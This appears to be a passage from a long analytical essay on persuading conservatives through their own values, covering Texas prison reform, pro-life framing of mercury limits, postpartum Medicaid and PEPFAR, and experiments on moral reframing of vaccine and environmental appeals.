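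Advocates later claimed much more, with Brandon and colleagues writing that the prison population had fallen by 14 per cent and crime by 29 per cent. State counts show a smaller fall in prisoners, from about 155,000 in 2007 to 145,474 in 2018, or 6 per cent. The 14 per cent figure may be the fall in prisoners per resident, since Texas's population was growing quickly. Dunklee and Larsen (2015), in *Examining the Texas Prison Reform Model*, objected that the state had not reduced the number of people it imprisoned and still had the fifth-highest incarceration rate in the country. The prison population fell steeply only later, to about 119,000 in 2021, when the pandemic halted jury trials and the state prison agency stopped taking new prisoners for several months.

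The crime figure needs even more care, because crime had been falling across the United States since the early 1990s. The national rate fell by roughly a quarter between 2007 and 2016, so most of the Texan decline would probably have happened anyway. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2010), a conservative think tank in Austin, linked the reforms to a 12.8 per cent drop in the crime rate since 2003, but for four of those years the main reform was a law diverting people caught with less than a gram of a drug. Dunklee and Larsen, arguing from the other side, made a similar mistake when they cited a finding that the states that cut imprisonment most had the largest falls in crime. Falling crime also leaves states with fewer people to imprison.

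The evidence better supports the weaker claim that Texas stopped the growth of its prisons without any visible rise in crime. That may be enough to persuade conservatives, since listeners who put safety first need to hear only that reform will not increase crime.

### The Right on Crime principles

In 2010 the foundation launched Right on Crime, a national campaign based on the Texan example. Signatories to its statement of principles included former House speaker Newt Gingrich, Ronald Reagan's former attorney general Edwin Meese, and anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist.

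The statement begins with thrift. Most of this audience saw thrift with public money as a moral value. Conservatives ask whether other public services get the best results at the lowest cost, and the signatories wanted to ask the same about prisons. The statement then appeals to distrust of government. A prison system that fails to reform people gets more prisoners and a bigger budget, and the signatories wanted to reward results instead. They also wanted to reserve criminal law for blameworthy or dangerous conduct. On personal responsibility, they wanted offenders to work and repay the people they had harmed, and victims to have a say in punishments. They hoped that families, charities and churches would help willing offenders to reform. This theme of redemption owed much to Christian prison ministries.

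Each of these values needs its own premise linking it to prison reform, and some of the links are strong. The foundation reported that in 2008 Texans on probation paid $46.8 million in restitution to victims, while the state's prisoners paid $501,000 in restitution, fines and court costs combined. A conservative who cares about victims could therefore prefer probation for a thief even if prison cost nothing. The argument about the reach of criminal law is sound but narrower. The television commentator John Stossel complained that Americans can serve federal time for transporting water hyacinths between states. That is a good reason to repeal the law, but it is irrelevant to how long a burglar should serve.

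The values can also conflict. A victim may want a longer sentence, and treatment for drug addiction is a government programme that costs money. The signatories did not rank the five values, which made it easier for libertarians and evangelicals to sign the same document but also left each listener free to put victims or punishment first in hard cases.

### Dagan and Teles on why conservatives listened

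These arguments were not new in 2010. Libertarians at the Cato Institute and *Reason* magazine had attacked the war on drugs for years, and mainstream conservatives had regarded them as eccentrics. In *The Conservative War on Prisons*, Dagan and Teles (2012) set out to explain why mainstream conservatives later listened.

Part of their answer is that the politics of crime had changed. Crime had fallen, and voters worried about it less. Democrats had passed harsh laws of their own, so Republicans gained less by attacking them as soft. After the attacks of September 2001, terrorism became the main security issue. Republicans had also won full control of states such as Texas, where they now had to pay for prisons, and they were growing more hostile to government spending in general.

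These changes made it easier for conservatives to reconsider, but Dagan and Teles argue that somebody still had to persuade them. Committed partisans ignore evidence that seems to threaten their identity until someone whose loyalty they trust tells them it is safe to accept, which Dagan and Teles call "identity vouching". The most effective person in this role was Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had helped pass severe sentencing laws and then served a federal sentence himself after a corruption case. Nolan called on friends he had made decades earlier in conservative youth politics. Norquist, who in 1993 had urged Republicans to campaign on crime now that the Cold War was over, said he listened because the questions came from David Keene, the head of the American Conservative Union. Conservatives who had seen prison guards as heroes, much like soldiers,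 began to see them as another group of public employees.

Liberals and centrists paid for much of this work but seldom publicized their support. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, funded Nolan's advocacy. It also hired a conservative pollster to test messages before settling on the language of "reinvestment".

The account draws on interviews and events in one movement, so it cannot show how much the vouching added to the argument. Still, the libertarians' long failure suggests that the argument alone was not enough. Dagan and Teles report that the leaders acted mainly for ideological, moral and personal reasons, and stressed savings because state officials would care about them. Norquist called the sums "pennies" compared with the cost of pensions and health care.

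Dagan and Teles doubted that other causes could copy this success. In *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015), they stress that no core group in the Republican coalition had a major stake in keeping prisons full. Evangelicals who called for action on climate change under the name "creation care" faced such a group, the energy companies, and failed. Dagan and Teles expected the method to work for causes that limit the state, such as restraining surveillance, and to fail for those that need more regulation or higher taxes.

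### Experiments on cost and fairness

Experiments can test the fiscal argument separately from who makes it. In 2019 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked students to recommend prison sentences for imaginary offenders, with or without information about what prison costs. In two experiments, with 109 and 398 participants, students who saw the costs chose shorter sentences. Students who did not see the costs chose sentences as severe as those chosen by students who were told that somebody else would pay. People apparently ignore the cost of punishment unless they are told about it. But the participants were students, and the experiments did not show whether cost information changes conservative voters' minds, or for how long.

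Arguments about fairness have had more mixed results. In 2007 the political scientists Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz reported that support for the death penalty among white Americans rose by about 12 percentage points after they were told it was unfair because most of the people executed were black. That result gave advocates a reason to talk about money instead of race. But when Ryden Butler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, they found little sign of a backlash. Neither study compared fairness arguments with cost arguments, so they do not show that cost arguments persuade better. At most, the evidence that talking about racial injustice must backfire is weaker now than it was when Right on Crime began.

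### How much money fewer prisoners save

The cost argument usually overstates the savings because it relies on an average. An advocate divides the prison budget by the number of prisoners and concludes that the state will save that much for each person it does not lock up. When one prisoner leaves, the state spends less on food and clothing, but most of the budget stays the same because the state still needs the same guards on the wing and still has to heat the building.

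The Vera Institute of Justice (2013), a research organisation that favours reform, illustrated the difference with figures from Washington State for 2009. The short-run marginal cost covers expenses that change as soon as one prisoner leaves. The long-run marginal cost also includes expenses, mainly staff, that fall only when prisoner numbers drop far enough to close a unit. The last column multiplies each figure by 1,000 prisoners.

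| Basis of the estimate | Annual cost per prisoner | Saving from 1,000 fewer prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $31,446 | $31.4 million |
| Long-run marginal cost | $13,921 | $13.9 million |
| Short-run marginal cost | $4,495 | $4.5 million |

An advocate who quotes the average cost therefore promises about seven times what the state will save at first, and more than twice what it will save even after closing a unit. Massachusetts had a similar gap, with an average cost of $46,000 and a marginal cost of $9,000.

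A smaller prison population saved Texas little money during the pandemic. According to the Legislative Budget Board's *Biennial Report on Adult Criminal Justice Populations* (2025), the number of people in state-run units fell from about 135,000 to 112,000, or 17 per cent, between 2019 and 2021, while the daily cost per prisoner rose from $64.35 to $77.02. Together, these figures imply that total spending fell by less than 1 per cent, even though the state had closed or idled some units. The pandemic brought expenses of its own, so the figures understate what a state would normally save by holding fewer prisoners.

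Officials still use the average cost per prisoner to estimate savings. In a 2025 estimate for a bill, the Texas Legislative Budget Board assumed 1,736 fewer prisoners at $77.49 a day, or about $49 million a year. Its analysts then called the saving indeterminate, partly because more people would be on parole. If costs in Texas follow the same pattern as in Washington State, the immediate saving would be nearer $7 million.

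The same arithmetic explains why the argument was so strong in 2007. Texas prisons were full, and state law made it hard to crowd more people in, so a few thousand extra prisoners would have required new buildings and the staff to run them. The linking premise is most secure when a state is about to build prisons. In a system with empty beds, releasing the same number of people saves little unless the governor is willing to close a prison and face the town that depends on it for jobs.

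### The objection that thrift protects only the easy cases

The main criticism of the cost argument came from scholars on the left. In *Cheap on Crime* (2015), the law professor Hadar Aviram argued that the 2008 financial crisis led politicians of both parties to discuss punishment as an expense. She granted that this had done some good, for example by weakening support for the death penalty. But a government can also save money by cutting classes and treatment, sending prisoners to cheaper prisons far from their families, or charging them for their stay. The cost argument gives no reason to reject these measures. A reform that depends on a budget crisis also may not outlast it.

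The political scientist Marie Gottschalk argued in *Caught* (2015) that reformers seek savings from the wrong group of prisoners. They concentrate on nonviolent offenders, whom voters are willing to release, but more than half of the people in state prisons are serving time for violent crimes. Legislators often offset leniency towards nonviolent offenders with longer sentences for violent ones. Gottschalk also doubted that economic downturns reduce imprisonment, since the American prison population grew during the Great Depression. Dunklee and Larsen similarly complained that a Texas reform designed to save money had done little to reduce the disproportionate imprisonment of African Americans.

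Dagan and Teles had answers to some of this. Texas passed its reforms with a large budget surplus, so a shortage of money cannot explain them. (Dunklee and Larsen wrote that the legislature faced a fiscal crisis, but the legislator they quote was describing one in 2003.) The reforms had already kept many thousands of people out of prison, and conservatives who began with cost sometimes went further. In 2010, some of them helped reduce the gap between federal sentences for crack and powder cocaine. That gap had mainly hurt black defendants. Dagan and Teles conceded, however, that the conservative critique had largely overlooked the broader problem of race.

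The reply is fair up to a point, but it leaves reform vulnerable in a different way. If falling crime made reform possible, and cheaper government did not, then the danger to reform is a rise in crime.

### The First Step Act, Louisiana and Texas since 2018

Murders rose sharply across the country in 2020, and the reforms then in place met different fates.

The First Step Act, which Donald Trump signed in December 2018 after the Senate passed it by 87 votes to 12, shortened some federal drug sentences and let many prisoners earn credits towards an earlier move to home confinement or supervised release. In 2023 Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called it a "jailbreak bill" and promised to repeal it if he became president. Congress did not repeal it, and in June 2025 Trump's prison officials told their staff to use it more fully. Cost was only one of the arguments for the act. When Trump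 praised it in his 2019 State of the Union address, he spoke of redemption and of sentences that had wrongly harmed black Americans. The act also supports Gottschalk's complaint, because it excludes people convicted of many violent crimes from earning the credits.

Louisiana reversed its reforms. In 2017, when it had the highest imprisonment rate in the country, it shortened sentences and widened parole with support from business leaders and religious conservatives, and its prison population fell by thousands. Jeff Landry, a Republican, became governor in January 2024 after campaigning against crime. Within two months the legislature had abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after that August and required most prisoners to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences. Murders in New Orleans had already begun to fall. Landry argued for the changes in the name of victims,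 whose interests Right on Crime had also cited in support of reform. For most Republican legislators, concern for victims now outweighed the expense of imprisonment.

Texas has not repealed its reforms, but it is adding prison capacity again. The Legislative Budget Board's *Review of January 2025 Adult Correctional Population Projections* (2025) predicts about 151,000 prisoners by 2030, some 14,000 more than the system can hold and close to the shortage that alarmed the legislature in 2007. Collier's *Summary of Approved Funding Decisions in SB1 & HB500* (2025) reports that this time legislators approved $301 million for 14 new dormitories and $190 million to reopen idle units. They also kept treatment programmes at their existing level and added $25 million to divert people before trial. Lonestar 99.5's *Texas Is Spending More Than $500 Million On Prison Expansion* puts the planned increase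 at about 5,600 beds. Texas had a large surplus in both 2007 and 2025, so its finances do not explain why it chose differently.

Prison costs may rise further. In October 2026, Texas appealed a federal judge's order to cool all its prisons by the end of 2029, which the prison agency expects to cost $1.5 billion (Nguyen, 2026, *Texas appeals order to cool all prisons by end of 2029*). A legislator who wanted only to avoid that expense could either try to hold fewer people or fight to leave the cells hot.

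## Public health as a pro-life duty

Legislators who value thrift will still spend money on things they value more. Many religious conservatives rank the sanctity of human life above almost everything else in politics, including thrift, so some public health advocates have appealed to that value.

1. Human life is sacred from conception.
2. This programme prevents deaths.
3. So people who believe the first statement must support the programme.

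The conclusion needs a further premise about what the sanctity of life requires. It may require people to save lives where they can, which would make being pro-life a duty to act, or it may only forbid them to kill the innocent, above all the unborn. People can fully obey a prohibition on killing, but a government could always save a few more lives by spending more, so it has to weigh a duty to save lives against other things. C. Everett Koop, the surgeon general under Ronald Reagan, accepted both the duty and the prohibition. He opposed abortion and campaigned against smoking and AIDS. But someone who accepts only the prohibition can agree with both numbered premises and still reject the conclusion.

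### Mercury and the unborn

In late 2011 the Evangelical Environmental Network, a Christian group that campaigns on pollution, ran advertisements urging senators to support the first national limits on mercury from coal-fired power plants. Mongabay's *Media campaign says mercury pollution a pro-life issue* (2011) put the cost at $250,000, though other reports gave $150,000. *The Testimony of the Rev. Mitchell C. Hescox* (2020) reprints the case Hescox, the network's president, made to a House subcommittee in February 2012. He opened in 2012 by citing a speech that the Republican Speaker, John Boehner, had given two weeks earlier at the March for Life, the annual rally against abortion, and in 2020 by citing Donald Trump's speech to the same march.

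Hescox linked coal pollution to the pro-life cause through mercury's effects on children before birth. Coal plants release mercury, which settles in water and builds up in fish. A pregnant woman who eats the fish passes the mercury to her child, who cannot excrete it and whose brain has little protection from it. Hescox said that about one American baby in six was born with a threatening level of mercury.

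The Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical think tank that opposes much environmental regulation, organised a reply from more than 30 Christian and anti-abortion leaders. Their statement, in IRD's *Protecting the Unborn and the Pro-Life Movement from a Misleading Environmentalist Tactic* (2012), defines "pro-life" narrowly: "The life in pro-life denotes not quality of life but life itself." The signatories held that a pro-life issue must involve both actual death and an intent to kill, and that mercury from power plants met neither test. The second test is stricter, because hardly anybody intends the deaths that public health officials try to prevent. It would also exclude an accidental AI catastrophe. The signatories did expect pro-life people to care about other risks, but as a matter of costs and benefits.

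They also had a practical reason to keep the meaning of "pro-life" narrow. Anti-abortion groups score legislators on their votes, and voters use the term as shorthand for a good score. According to WORLD's *Terminology fight*, the network thanked Senator Mark Pryor, who had voted the groups' way 4 per cent of the time, and rebuked Representative Bob Latta, who had always voted their way. Galen Carey of the National Association of Evangelicals, which supported the mercury limits, took a middle position in Christianity Today's *Is Mercury Pollution's Effect on Newborns a Pro-Life Issue?* He thought that being pro-life required more than opposing abortion, but that no politician who favoured abortion on demand could claim the label.

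Cornwall's founder, E. Calvin Beisner, also used the broad meaning against the rule. He argued in Baptist Press that it would raise electricity costs so much that 2,500 to 4,250 more people would die each year. In another column, he cited a 1999 study that estimated one extra death for every $15 million spent on complying with regulations. At that rate, the rule, which the Environmental Protection Agency estimated would cost $9.6 billion a year, would cause about 640 deaths a year. But the agency also expected the rule to prevent between 4,200 and 11,000 premature deaths a year, so on its figures the rule would prevent far more deaths than it caused.

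Both sides misdescribed the danger from mercury. The "one in six" were babies whose estimated exposure exceeded a reference level of 5.8 parts per billion in blood. The agency had built a tenfold safety margin into that level, so a baby above it was not necessarily harmed. Beisner replied that only one baby in a thousand exceeded the level and that nobody had detected harm below 85 parts per billion, but mercury is not known to be harmless below 85. A scientific review used that figure to mark the exposure at which twice as many children would have abnormally low test scores.

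Most of the deaths in the agency's forecast were from soot, which the same equipment removes. The agency valued the cut in soot and smog at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, and the part of the mercury benefit it could measure at only $4 million to $6 million. (A letter from evangelical leaders, which Hescox attached to his testimony, gives the mercury figure as $6 billion, about a thousand times too high.) Later studies put the harm from mercury in the billions, but the campaigners had still chosen the pollutant that fitted their audience's values over the one that killed more people. This became a problem in 2018, when the agency planned to stop counting the benefits of cutting soot. Hescox then had to argue that health benefits should be counted however they are labelled.

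The limits took effect, and by 2020 mercury from power plants had fallen by 85 per cent, according to Hescox. Cheap natural gas was closing coal plants in the same years, so the rule was not the only cause. In February 2026 the agency repealed a stricter version from 2024, and it expects the repeal to save $670 million (EPA, 2026). The network protested that the repeal endangered children. The repeal returns power plants to the 2012 standards (National Law Review, *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, 2026), which the original campaign defended.

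### Medicaid for new mothers in Mississippi

Republicans in Mississippi accepted, within limits, a pro-life duty to people already born. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*, a Mississippi case, and the state banned nearly all abortions. State health officials expected 5,000 more births a year. Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, normally covered new mothers in Mississippi for 60 days after the birth. Federal emergency rules had extended that coverage since 2020 but were about to end. The state Senate had previously voted to extend coverage to 12 months, but the House speaker, Philip Gunn, had blocked the bill in committee in 2021 and 2022.

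Governor Tate Reeves endorsed the extension in February 2023, in a statement that *Governor Reeves* (Corder, 2023) printed in full. Reeves said that the data on its benefits had not swayed him. He argued instead that Mississippi had led the fight against abortion, that more children would now be born there, and that conservatives might have to do things that made them "philosophically uncomfortable" to support the mothers.

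People who use "pro-life" in the narrow sense can accept this argument more easily than Hescox's, because it doesn't depend on a general duty to save lives, only on the duty of a state that forbids abortion to help the women who must then give birth. When Governor Tate Reeves signed the bill in March, he added that such help would make it easier for women to choose birth, according to a press release from his office.

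The competing value was distrust of government benefits. Gunn had told reporters in 2022 that the state should look for ways to keep people off Medicaid, according to the Mississippi Free Press. He let the bill through after the state's Medicaid director wrote to him in its favour. Gunn said in Our Tupelo's *Speaker Philip Gunn will not block postpartum Medicaid extension from House passage* that the director had assured him the bill would add nobody to the rolls and did not count as Medicaid expansion. He therefore did not have to choose between helping mothers and limiting government. The House passed the bill by 89 votes to 29. Reeves made the same distinction and repeated his opposition to a general expansion, which could have covered up to 300,000 more people, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *New Pro-Life Agenda* (2023).

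In Wisconsin the same argument failed in the same year. A Republican nurse in the state assembly proposed a similar extension and called it a pro-life bill. ProPublica reports that two-thirds of the assembly, 66 of 99 members, co-sponsored it, but the speaker, Robin Vos, who controls the agenda, would not allow a vote.

The claim that the extension saves babies is plausible but hard to check. Missy McGee, the bill's sponsor in the Mississippi House, argued that a year of care would space out pregnancies, which would reduce premature births. HealthDay's *Mississippi declares public health emergency over infant deaths* (2025) reports that the state declared the emergency after infant deaths rose from about 8 per 1,000 births in 2020 to 9.7 in 2024. The rise does not show that the law failed, because the law continued cover that mothers already had. But most infant deaths happen in the first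 month, when the old rule also covered the mother, so the extension could prevent those deaths only by improving her health before a later pregnancy.

### PEPFAR and the abortion dispute

The largest programme that conservatives have supported as a way of saving lives is PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. George W. Bush proposed it in January 2003 as "a work of mercy" and asked Congress for $15 billion over five years. The law authorising it reserved a third of the prevention money for promoting abstinence, which pleased religious conservatives. The Mexico City Policy, which Republican presidents impose and Democratic presidents rescind, denies American aid to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion. Bush extended the policy in August 2003 but kept PEPFAR out of the abortion dispute by exempting HIV work.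 Donald Trump applied the policy to PEPFAR in 2017, and Joe Biden rescinded it in 2021.

Congress renewed PEPFAR three times with support from both parties. In June 2023, with another renewal due, Representative Chris Smith, who had sponsored the last one, wrote to colleagues that Biden had "hijacked" the programme to promote abortion. The Family Research Council's *Stop the Co-opting of PEPFAR* (Del Turco, 2023) counted 26 "pro-abortion" groups among 107 international partners and reported that they had spent $1.34 billion of PEPFAR money in two years, a sum that covers all their PEPFAR work, including testing and drugs. Devex's *US lawmaker joins anti-abortion chorus of PEPFAR opponents* pointed out that American law forbids the programme to pay for abortions. A reproductive-rights group replied in its *Washington Memo* (2023) that the organisations Smith had named used private money for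 abortion.

*Pro-Life Organizations Position on PEPFAR Reauthorization* (2023), a letter from twelve conservative groups to Republican leaders, answered this defence. The groups praised PEPFAR for saving more than 25 million lives and wanted it to continue, but they opposed any renewal for more than a year unless Congress permanently excluded organisations that perform, promote or support abortion. They argued that a promise not to spend PEPFAR money on abortion was inadequate because money is "completely fungible", so a grant for HIV drugs frees an organisation's own money for other uses.

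The grant frees money for other uses only if the organisation would otherwise have paid for the HIV drugs itself. If it would not have, the grant buys extra treatment and frees nothing. The signatories gave no evidence that the organisation would have paid. Their argument also has no obvious limit, since a grant for almost any purpose could free money in the same way.

Religious authorities disagreed about the facts. The signatories cited 129 African leaders who feared that abortion was entering the programme. The National Association of Evangelicals supported renewal and commended a letter in which 350 African churches called the allegation "strange, unfounded, and unfortunate", as quoted in The Daily Signal. The head of PEPFAR, John Nkengasong, said the programme had never supported abortion and never would. But in January 2025, officials told Congress that four nurses in Mozambique whose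 salaries PEPFAR paid had performed 21 abortions since 2021. This broke the law, though the breach was tiny for a programme that treats some 20 million people.

Anti-abortion groups enforced their position through their scorecards. As Christianity Today's *Pro-Life Dispute Leaves Program for HIV/AIDS Patients in Peril* explains, a vote to renew PEPFAR without the new conditions would have lowered a legislator's score. The five-year renewal failed. Congress let some of PEPFAR's legal provisions lapse, renewed them for one year in March 2024, and let them lapse again in March 2025. The programme survived because Congress can fund a programme without renewing its authorisation.

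The greater damage came in January 2025, when the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. In *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*, Kent (2026) describes a paediatrician in Tanzania who was introducing new treatments for children with HIV when a caller told her to stop work at once. The administration later allowed some services to resume and named preventing mother-to-child transmission as a priority, but health workers told Kent that it had cut that work too. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026) reports that by late 2025 the number of people on treatment was stable, but fewer people were starting treatment and prevention had shrunk.

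The administration now defends the remaining global health aid mainly as serving the national interest. In its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025), the State Department promises to make America "safer, stronger, and more prosperous", partly by stopping outbreaks before they reach the country. Under the strategy, the United States signs five-year agreements with partner governments, which must spend more of their own money as American aid declines (KFF, *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements*, 2026). Officials have also widened the Mexico City Policy to cover most nonmilitary foreign aid. In November 2026, members of Congress introduced new bills to fund global health, which Hull (2026), in *Global Health Watch*, reads as a sign of resistance to the cuts.

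### When a shared value gives opponents a veto

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's definition of defeat helps to explain why PEPFAR's supporters found the abortion objection so hard to answer. Under that definition, an objection succeeds with anyone who believes its factual claims, unless they rank the argument's value above the objection's. The argument for PEPFAR and the objection both appealed to the sanctity of life, so no audience could rank one value above the other. If PEPFAR's supporters had argued only from national security, they could have hoped that some listeners cared more about security than about where a partner's private money went. But they had argued that life is sacred, so they could hardly ask the same listeners to care less about it.

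Advocates could still ask listeners to count lives, since on any count PEPFAR saves far more than it could plausibly end. That argument works with people who think being pro-life means having a duty to save lives. It fails with those who see it as a prohibition on killing, because they believe that no number of lives saved entitles anyone to take part in a killing. For them, even a remote link to abortion can be enough to condemn a programme, whatever its benefits.

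This kind of objection becomes a veto when the people raising it also control something the advocate needs. The renewal needed votes from House Republicans, who wanted good scores from the anti-abortion groups. In the mercury case, many similar groups could reject Hescox's use of the word "pro-life", but the environment agency could issue its rule without them. In Mississippi, nobody could plausibly link a new mother's check-ups to abortion, so opponents had to argue about the size of government instead, and a letter from an official settled that argument.

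Before appealing to a value, an advocate who wants to avoid a veto has to check whether the programme is linked to anything that value forbids. Bush's 2003 exemption prevented a quarrel for years, but it depended on a president's decision and lasted only while both sides left it alone.

### Masks, vaccines and fetal cell lines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some Christian leaders called masks and vaccines pro-life because they protected old and sick people. Pope Francis called vaccination "an act of love". Masks have no connection with abortion, so their opponents mostly appealed to liberty, and some borrowed the abortion-rights slogan "my body, my choice". Vaccines did have a connection with abortion, because Johnson & Johnson grew its vaccine in cells descended from a fetus aborted in 1985, and Pfizer and Moderna tested theirs on a cell line from a fetus in the early 1970s. The vaccines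 contain no fetal tissue, but some people who believed that life is sacred refused them because they saw them as the product of a killing.

The argument resembles the one about fungible money, since both treat an indirect link to abortion as complicity. The link is weaker here in one respect, because researchers can keep growing the same cells without any new abortion, whereas a grant could conceivably help pay for one.

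The Vatican's doctrinal office ruled in December 2020 that Catholics could take vaccines made or tested with cell lines from aborted fetuses when no others were available, because the connection to the original abortions was remote. It added that vaccination should be voluntary. The American bishops advised Catholics to choose Pfizer or Moderna over Johnson & Johnson if they could. A few bishops, among them Joseph Strickland of Tyler, Texas, rejected any use of the cells. Robert Jeffress, a Baptist pastor in Dallas and an ally of Trump, told objectors that they would also have to give up Tylenol and ibuprofen.

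The Catholic leaders with the most authority on pro-life questions decided in favour of the vaccine, so the objection never became a general reason for Catholics to refuse it. Many individual workers still cited it when they asked their employers for religious exemptions from vaccine mandates.

### Experiments with vaccine appeals

The studies below examined moral and religious appeals for vaccines, but none tested the claim that vaccination protects the sanctity of life. Some concern the sanctity foundation in the sense of purity, and a person can care intensely about purity without having a view on abortion.

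This work began with two surveys that Avnika Amin and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2017. They asked American parents, about 1,000 in the first survey and fewer in the second, about their moral values and their doubts about vaccines. Compared with the least hesitant parents, the most hesitant had about twice the odds of strongly emphasizing purity (odds ratio 2.11) and liberty (2.19). Hesitancy was not significantly associated with care or fairness, which most vaccine campaigns appeal to. The researchers suggested that campaigners should appeal to purity and liberty, but they tested no messages. *Why we should care about moral foundations*, a later paper based on two surveys about COVID-19, found a similar but less stable pattern, linking lower vaccination intentions to purity in one survey and to liberty in the other.

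The surveys can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that purity is a reason to refuse a vaccine. *Incivility in COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate Discourse and Moral Foundations* suggests that supporters may see the virus as the contaminant, while opponents see the vaccine as one. An advocate who reminds hesitant parents to keep their children pure may therefore strengthen their objection.

In *Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes*, Winters, Christie and colleagues (2024) tested a purity message on 1,511 parents in Argentina. Half saw a post from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, urging them to keep their children free from "disgusting diseases like polio and measles". Their trust in vaccines was 0.33 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of the other half, who saw no post. The gain may therefore have come from the UNICEF logo, the picture of a smiling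 child or the reminder itself, rather than the purity wording. Only a quarter of the parents placed themselves on the political right. Among the 111 parents whose children had missed vaccinations, the estimated effect was slightly larger but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

*Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy* compared the wording of official Dutch brochures from 2011 to 2019 with actual vaccinations recorded in the national register. More parents vaccinated their children when the brochures used more language about authority and liberty, while the link with purity was weak. Officials did not vary the wording at random, so other changes over those years could explain the pattern.

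The best-known experiment on religious Americans varied whether the speaker was presented as religious. Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, recruited 1,765 unvaccinated Christians who were at least moderately religious. All saw a biography and video of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, and read an essay about doctors' support for the vaccines. For half of them, the biography identified Collins as a Christian, he began the video by declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay mentioned that many medical experts are religious. Both groups received the same medical case for the vaccines.

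| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Effect of the religious cues | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to get vaccinated | +1.45 | 0.16 to 2.73 |
| Willingness to encourage others | +1.69 | 0.27 to 3.11 |
| Trust in the expert | +8.42 | 6.11 to 10.72 |
| Belief that the expert shares one's values | +14.2 | 12.1 to 16.3 |

The cues made participants see Collins as much more like themselves and somewhat more trustworthy, but barely changed what they planned to do. The effects were larger among more religious participants. Chu and colleagues did not check whether anyone was later vaccinated.

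A related 2021 experiment by Sophia Pink and colleagues varied the speaker's party. Among 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans, those who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 5.7 per cent higher than those who saw no politician, and 7 per cent higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it. As with Collins, the participants learned mainly that someone on their own side approved of the vaccine.

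## The experiments that tested moral reframing

Experiments on moral reframing vary the argument, whereas the vaccine experiments with Francis Collins and with Republican politicians mainly varied the speaker. In a typical moral reframing experiment, participants read a short text in favour of a policy and then say how far they support it. The experimenters vary the moral value the text appeals to. Most of the studies that made the technique known appeared between 2013 and 2018 and had only a few hundred participants each. Researchers have since tested the idea on a much larger scale.

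### Purity, patriotism and the environment

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmentalists were failing to persuade conservatives partly because they argued almost entirely from care. Research assistants rated how much 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment used each of the five foundations. Care scored highest in both, and purity scored lowest.

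The researchers then wrote an environmental argument based on purity and tested it on 308 people recruited through Craigslist. One group read that humans were destroying the environment and must protect it, next to pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. Another group read that the environment had become contaminated and that people must clean and purify it, next to pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of rubbish. A control group read a history of neckties.

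Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on concern for the environment than those who read the care text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Their belief in global warming was higher by similar amounts. They also supported environmental laws more than readers of the care text did, but their 0.29-point lead over the necktie group was not statistically significant. Liberals gave much the same answers whichever text they read.

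The "conservatives" in this result were only slightly conservative. The researchers estimated how attitudes varied with ideology in each group, then calculated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. The average participant was fairly liberal, at 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), so this person would score about 4.4, just right of the midpoint. The texts differed in subject as well as in values, so someone may worry more about dirty drinking water than about coral reefs without caring especially about purity.

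In the same year, Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013), in *Getting Liberals and Conservatives to Go Green*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They wrote one recycling appeal based on the individualizing foundations and one based on the binding foundations. The New Republic's *This Is How to Convince Conservatives to Recycle* quotes both. In the first, they told readers that their actions could "help care for others". In the second, they called recycling a civic duty and added that "we can follow the advice of important leaders". In a field study, the researchers tracked households' recycling and found that each appeal worked better with the people whose values it matched. The study covered 113 households over 14 weeks, according to Chen Xing's *Notes on Kidwell et al (2013)*.

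This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answered a minute after reading, but the sample was small. The 113 households average fewer than 30 for each combination of political side and appeal. Recycling is also a small step for a conservative, who can sort bottles without accepting any new regulation.

In 2016, Christopher Wolsko and colleagues reported further success with appeals that combined several binding values, presenting environmental protection as patriotic and as a matter of obeying authority. Pacific Standard's *How to Appeal to a Conservative's Inner Conservationist* quotes their conclusion that conservatives' views "shifted substantially in the pro-environmental direction". A later replication failed to reproduce this result.

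### Health care, military spending, marriage and language

Environmental studies alone could not show whether reframing works on other issues or on liberals. Martin Day and colleagues tested both in 2014, with messages about a sentence long. They distinguished two possible effects of a moral frame. It might entrench people in a view they already hold, as when a conservative reads a moral argument for free markets, or persuade them towards the other side's view, as when a conservative reads a moral argument for regulating the economy.

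Day, Fiske and colleagues (2014) ran two studies, the first presenting conservative positions and the second presenting liberal ones. The main results clearly supported entrenchment, with conservatives becoming more conservative in the first study and liberals more liberal in the second. Evidence for persuasion was weaker. Conservatives moved somewhat towards liberal positions when the wording appealed to their values, but liberals did not move towards conservative ones. In *Additional Analyses of Participants' Written Responses*, the researchers also examined ten written answers from each of 271 people in the first study.

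In 2015, Feinberg and Willer suggested that one-sentence messages might be too slight to persuade opponents. They published four experiments of their own, using articles of roughly 260 to 350 words, written like newspaper opinion pieces. Two were aimed at conservatives and two at liberals. The table shows how much more the target audience supported the policy after reading the reframed article than after the comparison text. Participants rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

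| Policy and audience | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Participants | Difference in support | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
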